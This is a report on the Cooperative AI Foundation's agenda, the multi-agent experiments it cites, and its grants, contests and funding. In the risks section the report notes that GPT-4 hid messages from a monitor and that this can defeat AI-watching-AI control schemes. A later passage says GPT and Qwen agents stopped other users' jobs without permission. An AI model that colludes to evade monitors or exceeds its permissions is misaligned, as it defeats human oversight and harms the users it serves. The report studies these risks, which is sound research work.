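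But flexibility can be exploited. An agent willing to accept either principle always ends up following the one preferred by a partner that accepts only one. Each owner therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents with different principles get nothing. Threats work in a similar way, since whoever commits first wins unless both commit, although the experiments did not include threats as such. The agents were also very simple and knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators rarely do. Still, the experiments show that good intentions on both sides don't remove the bargaining problem, which is the main reason to treat it separately from alignment.

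### From opportunities to risks

The 2020 paper was largely about opportunities, such as how AI might help countries prepare for pandemics, and left the dangers to a section near the end. Four years later, CAIF devoted its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), to the dangers. It sorts the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong into three failure modes. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, defined broadly to include any outcome in which everyone could have done better. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want.

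Their evidence for these varies in strength. For miscoordination, they trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained models. The researchers chose rules that conflict, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads. Still, each model did what its rules required, so this is a clear case of alignment not being enough to prevent miscoordination.

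In one test of conflict, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54 percent of cases, though newer models may do better. Evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins then rose by 28 percent where two stations competed. The programs were fairly simple, and nobody needed to tell them to collude. In another experiment, the older model GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26 percent of the time. This matters for safety because several plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to watch another, and they fail if the two work together.

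The report also lists seven risk factors that make such failures more likely:

- information that some agents have and others lack
- networks that spread errors
- competition that rewards bad traits
- feedback loops between agents that keep adapting to each other
- problems of commitment and trust
- goals or abilities that appear only in the group
- new openings for attackers

The agenda had moved a long way since 2020, when it treated commitment mainly as an ability to build into AI systems. Hammond and colleagues still count the inability to commit as a cause of failure, but they also list threats and mistaken commitments among the dangers, and "limiting commitment power" among the possible remedies. This brought CAIF's published agenda closer to what had concerned CLR and the donor from the start. Clifton, then still at CLR, was one of the report's organisers. The report carries a notice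 that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of CAIF, its trustees or its funders.

### What happens when AI agents work in groups

By 2026, researchers could test the central premise on AI agents that do useful work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95 percent of cases to be caught at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest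 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. This seems to support the argument in *Nature* that cooperative skill doesn't automatically come with general ability. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so greater capability doesn't reliably close or widen the gap.

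Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, and often no agent tested the whole program or fixed the harm it found. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The AI model that labelled these behaviours had to support each label with a quotation, but it also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased the labels. The explanation also fits the news task less well.

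Letting team members chat or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with power to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. However, the agents all worked for the same employer towards the same goals, so the experiment is about miscoordination and provides little evidence about bargaining between rivals.

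Two copies of a model might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to choose as it does, but this similarity can cause problems in tasks that need agents to make different choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents received no number in their instructions, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Almost the same total number of agents chose the most popular option with shared numbers as with different ones, so the improvement came from how those choices were spread across the groups.

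*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the closest test of the 2020 argument. It uses 77 scenarios in which people's requests compete for something scarce, and compares a coordinator, one agent that serves everybody, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can send messages. The table shows results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the last gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

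| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

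Most of these failures were more mundane than the ones CAIF's founders had in mind. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the meals and trips setting, the request nearly always went to the agent making the booking, but that agent had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it booked. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every request at once. People with competing interests may be unwilling to trust a single agent with all their requests.

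Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. This bears directly on differential progress, because a researcher who measured cooperation only by the group's total output could end up rewarding agents for interfering with other users' jobs.

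Simple rules restored much of the lost performance. With better instructions, the Opus 5 clinic team rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator. When the researchers reran failed meal and trip bookings, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of the Opus 5 cases, compared with 46 percent for a plain rerun. These rules are institutions in the 2020 paper's terms, and they worked better than just giving agents a way to talk. But they needed someone with authority over the whole system, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that a team lead isn't always available when such systems arise on their own. Two rival companies would first have to agree on whose rules to use, which brings back the bargaining problem. None of these experiments tested binding threats.

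CAIF does not appear to have funded *Aligning AI Teams* or *Worse Together*. Both papers credit the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company in which CAIF's donor had invested. They also cite CAIF's 2025 report as related work, which shows that the researchers knew the foundation's agenda but not that it prompted their experiments.

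## What the foundation has funded and what came of it

CAIF chose its first two grants before researchers had a regular way to apply. On the *Announcements* page of its first website, it named two university labs and asked everyone else to wait unless they had a small and urgent request. It did not open a call with several deadlines a year until 2024.

### How a proposal becomes a grant

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) judges research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, three tests that many philanthropic organisations use. It considers a line of research important if it is likely to make advanced AI more cooperatively intelligent for everyone's benefit, neglected if nobody else is likely to do it, and tractable if it lends itself especially well to progress. The neglectedness test departs most from academic habit. If several groups are racing to solve a problem, CAIF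 sees a reason to spend elsewhere, since somebody will solve it regardless, even though such a race would usually suggest that the problem matters. CAIF wants improvements over the next 10 to 20 years, or longer, that would have been unlikely without its support.

Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* rules, applicants can live anywhere and need neither a doctorate nor a university post. They can request £10,000 or more for up to two years, with at most 10 percent for overheads. The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. It also gives lower priority to work on agents that share a goal, because it believes the most important failures happen between agents with different objectives. It would probably have scored the 2026 experiments on teams of AI programmers poorly for that reason.

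In 2024 every applicant to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) sent a full proposal. CAIF received a little over 350 across four deadlines, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked two more applicants for revisions. It spent less than half its grant budget. *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* describes several problems with the process. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, which CAIF blamed on its own failure to explain what it wanted. Outside experts held most of the decision-making power, but they had other priorities, changed from round to round, and were not accountable for the results. Detailed feedback took up senior staff time, and rejected applicants often read it as encouragement to resubmit proposals that had little chance however they were revised.

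Since 2025, applicants have sent a two-page outline first. CAIF invites a few of them to write a full proposal, which they can revise in response to reviewers before the decision. A new track for early-career researchers offers up to £100,000. Staff now make the recommendations and advisers check them, which makes it clearer who is responsible but reduces independence somewhat. CAIF had originally relied on advisers partly to avoid the bias that can arise when very few people make the decisions. It also accepts wrongly rejecting a few more outlines in order to cut its effort on the early stages by about 40 percent.

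By July 2025 CAIF had published descriptions of 17 research grants. The table sorts them by start year, with amounts in other currencies converted to dollars at approximate rates.

| Project began | Grants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | $0.7 million |
| 2022 | 0 | $0 |
| 2023 | 5 | $0.9 million |
| 2024 | 7 | $1.9 million |
| 2025 | 3 | $0.2 million |

These totals differ from the yearly figures in CAIF's accounts, which also include fellowships and use different dates. CAIF had described three of its 2025 grants and had yet to describe four more, so the number of grants probably rose under the new process. The three it had described were small, though, and totaled less than a quarter of what the 2024 call awarded.

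### From game theory to humanitarian talks

CAIF's first major grant was $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University. CERR, which had just set up CAIF, gave the lab another $3 million directly, so CAIF's grant criteria and trustees had no formal part in that larger gift.

FOCAL works on the game theory that advanced AI agents will need. Standard game theory is designed for human players, and software differs from people in ways that can change the results. For instance, a company could let its rival read its agent's program. In the prisoner's dilemma over the computer cluster, both companies could submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Each company would then get 3. A company that switched to any other program would face a defector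 and get at most 1, so neither would gain by switching, and they would need no court to enforce the deal. The arrangement is fragile, because a one-character difference between the programs would make both defect and leave each company with 1. Making such arrangements robust requires theoretical work.

Work like this rarely produces results that outsiders can use within a few years. FOCAL's clearest products so far are papers and trained people. CAIF lists a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld among the foundations of its 2026 funding call, and two of CAIF's first 16 PhD fellows came from the lab.

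The other early grant paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford as its first postdoctoral researcher. CAIF announced the grant as $200,000 and now lists it as £166,370 for 2021 to 2023. The lab studies agents that take into account how other agents learn and may influence that learning. Such an agent can steer a rival towards cooperation but could also teach it to give in to demands, which makes the work a clear example of the dual-use problem. Schroeder de Witt later co-wrote CAIF's report on multi-agent risks and supervised two CAIF PhD fellows.

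Sophia Hatz's project at Uppsala University directly addresses the dual-use problem. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher, received 639,830 Swedish kronor (about £50,000) for 2025 and 2026 to develop practical ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce. CAIF would struggle to favour useful abilities over dangerous ones without a way to tell them apart, so this may be one of its best-targeted grants, though also one of its smallest. The project was just starting when CAIF described it and had no results yet.

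Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard has a $213,707 grant for 2024 to 2027 to help people negotiate in humanitarian crises. In these negotiations, several parties with different goals have to form coalitions over many rounds, and their information is often in unstructured case files. The project uses language models to extract the important facts and trains other AI agents to suggest coalition strategies. The team plans to test the method on lay users in invented scenarios and on real frontline negotiators. The project is close to the 2020 agenda's hope that AI can help people cooperate, and it could show a practical benefit sooner than FOCAL's theoretical work. CAIF listed no results for it in July 2025.

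Wolfram Barfuss at Bonn received €172,000 to study when learning agents start to cooperate without anyone designing them to, and had a paper accepted by the journal *PNAS*. Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington received $293,574 to study how norms emerge among self-interested agents, partly with GovSim, the test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries and pastures. Kleiman-Weiner and others published GovSim in 2024, the year the grant began, so CAIF probably funded an extension of that work rather than its start.

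CAIF also gave £74,344 to CLR, the group that had advised CERR to fund CAIF. The grant supports Mia Taylor's project on how AI systems come to have goals about other agents, such as spite, and whether a model is more likely to adopt such a goal in later training if its training data contain more behaviour that fits the goal. The project suits CAIF's mission, and the grant came four years after CERR's commitment, so it is weak evidence that CLR gave its advice for gain. But money from one donor has now reached CLR both directly and through CAIF, which CLR helped to create.

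### The Concordia Contest

CAIF has funded two contests that test whether AI agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. A $134,175 grant to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT supported the first, in 2023, which had a $10,000 prize pool and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. The agents in that contest learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds. The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 with Google DeepMind as co-sponsor, tested language models instead. Its 197 participants made 878 submissions, and 25 teams entered a final agent.

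Concordia is Google DeepMind's software for text-based worlds that work like a tabletop role-playing game. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it wants to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five settings:

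- friends agree on a pub, although each has a favourite and some pubs turn out to be closed
- fruit merchants haggle over prices
- workers decide whether to strike, when anyone who stays at work keeps earning and still benefits if the strike succeeds
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, with time to talk before they choose

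All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants wrote only the code around it, which might store memories, do sums or make the model consider certain questions before acting, so no team could win by paying for a better model. They practised on public scenarios, then the organisers tested the agents on 14 new ones. In some tests, copies of a team's agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperating alongside a few of the organisers' characters, who might be selfish. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adopt the group's habits.

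Agents earned points for their own success, but in most scenarios they could do well only by finding deals that helped others too. The organisers rescaled the points so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 was the best. The average score was 0.426. They ranked the agents by Elo rating, the system used in chess. The leader was rated 1588, and a simple baseline called the "rational agent" was rated 1477. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 111-point lead would beat the other about 65 percent of the time.

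The Cooperative AI Foundation reports in its 2024 accounts that 15 entries did better than the best baseline, which matches the Elo ranking, where 15 agents rank above the rational agent. But Smith and colleagues found that only five had a statistically clear advantage, so five is the better figure for how many teams improved on the baseline.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline. This is awkward for a funder that favours differential progress, because persuasion is just as useful to a manipulator.

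In the final, the top five agents and the baseline played with one another. The agent that had led the first round came last, behind the baseline, and the agent that had placed fourth won. An agent's rating thus depends heavily on which agents it plays with, so it is hard to treat any one ranking as a measure of cooperative intelligence. Rankings can also give contestants a reason to hold their partners back. The Cooperative AI Foundation discussed this problem in a July 2026 blog post, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

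Several teams reported much higher scores in practice runs than in the test, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The model also produced irrelevant text at times, and because the contest used only one model, Smith and colleagues could not tell whether low scores came from poor cooperation or a weak model. Today's agents run on far more capable models, so the average score is a poor guide to how they would do. But the scenarios and code are public, so anyone can run the test again.

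### Fellowships, events and teaching

CAIF spent £278,142 on PhD fellowships in 2024. It judged 30 percent of the applications relevant and of high quality, and chose 16 fellows, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits. The accounts list 150 applications, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 177. At least six of the fellows had supervisors whom CAIF had also funded, and another, Chandler Smith, worked for CAIF. Some of this overlap is to be expected in a small field, and CAIF used outside assessors as well as staff. But the overlap also means that the programme mostly supported people already close to cooperative AI. CAIF announced a second group of fellows in February 2026, and a separate fellowship in Africa finished that June.

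In 2024, CAIF gave smaller sums to two existing training programmes. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, received £54,544, and PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, received £14,533. CAIF also ran a four-day summer school for 46 people, mostly new or prospective PhD students, and a retreat for 38 senior researchers. Its events cost £249,931 that year. It put an introductory course online, and Impact Academy India used parts of it in its own teaching. At the 2026 summer school, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, teams spent the second half of the week drafting research proposals and looking for weaknesses in them, a sensible exercise given how many of the 2024 proposals missed the point.

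### The $10 million call

In June 2026 CAIF announced its largest funding effort so far, a call worth up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports it too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) sets out four themes:

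- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how networks of agents gain abilities or fail
- the security of systems for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents

The call is for settings in which different people or organisations deploy the agents, so it targets the bargaining and trust problems that the 2026 team experiments mostly left out. Applicants could request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years. If every award were for the maximum, the money would cover ten projects. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers also ask whether companies would solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. This is the neglectedness test again, and it matters more when a company is one of the funders.

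Schmidt Sciences runs the call, and one or more partners may fund each winning project. The partners have not published how much each is paying, so CAIF's share of the $10 million could be anything from a small part to most of it. The total is two thirds of CERR's original commitment and well over twice the value of the 17 grants in the table. Applications closed in early August, and awards are due in autumn 2026. CAIF had announced none by September 9.

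### What difference the money made

CAIF published its first impact report in March 2025, covering its work through the end of 2024. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, explains that the report mostly describes CAIF's activities and why it expects them to matter, since many projects were unfinished and their effects would take years to appear. Tilli, who was then in charge of grants, still sees "many early indications" that the work is promising. These indications are participant numbers and survey answers, such as the 74 percent of summer school attendees who felt more motivated to work on cooperative AI. People surveyed at the end of an enjoyable week tend to answer generously, and greater motivation may not lead to a career in the field.

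CAIF's funding has produced papers, two contests with reusable tests, and a cohort of young researchers. Effects on policy and on AI companies are harder to find. CAIF's best example in policy is its part in drafting the European Code of Practice, which came from staff work rather than a research grant. It is unknown whether CAIF's additions have changed any company's behavior.

The strongest sign that CAIF has influenced developers is Google DeepMind's part in the 2026 call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes a decade of work on making individual models safe and presents the funding as a response to a new era of many interacting agents. CAIF has argued for this shift since it began. But the original proposal for the field came largely from DeepMind researchers, so it may mainly have been the company that influenced the charity. No published evidence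 shows that a developer has changed a model because of CAIF-funded research.

CAIF's money made more difference to some projects than to others. FOCAL would probably exist without it, because CERR, which also funds CAIF, gave FOCAL $3 million. CAIF says its Oxford grant helped a lab grow faster. The contests needed a sponsor, and academics have few other ways to fund them, so CAIF has a stronger claim to have made a difference there.

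The 2024 call is the best evidence of how much difference more money would make. CAIF was short of good proposals and had funds for at least twice as much research as it found worth supporting, so another million dollars would have achieved little that year. Some applicants with promising ideas never resubmitted after a rejection, and may have found other funding or dropped the idea. More money could have supported more fellows, though. By CAIF's figures, about 45 fellowship applicants were relevant and of high quality, nearly three for every place.

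The field has also become less neglected. In 2021 hardly anyone else funded this research. By 2026 four other organisations were backing the same call, and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were running some of the best experiments without CAIF's help. CAIF may have contributed to that growth, or it may have been early to a subject that AI agents would have made important anyway. Comparing the later work of CAIF's fellows with that of the strong applicants it turned down would be an inexpensive way to start finding out.
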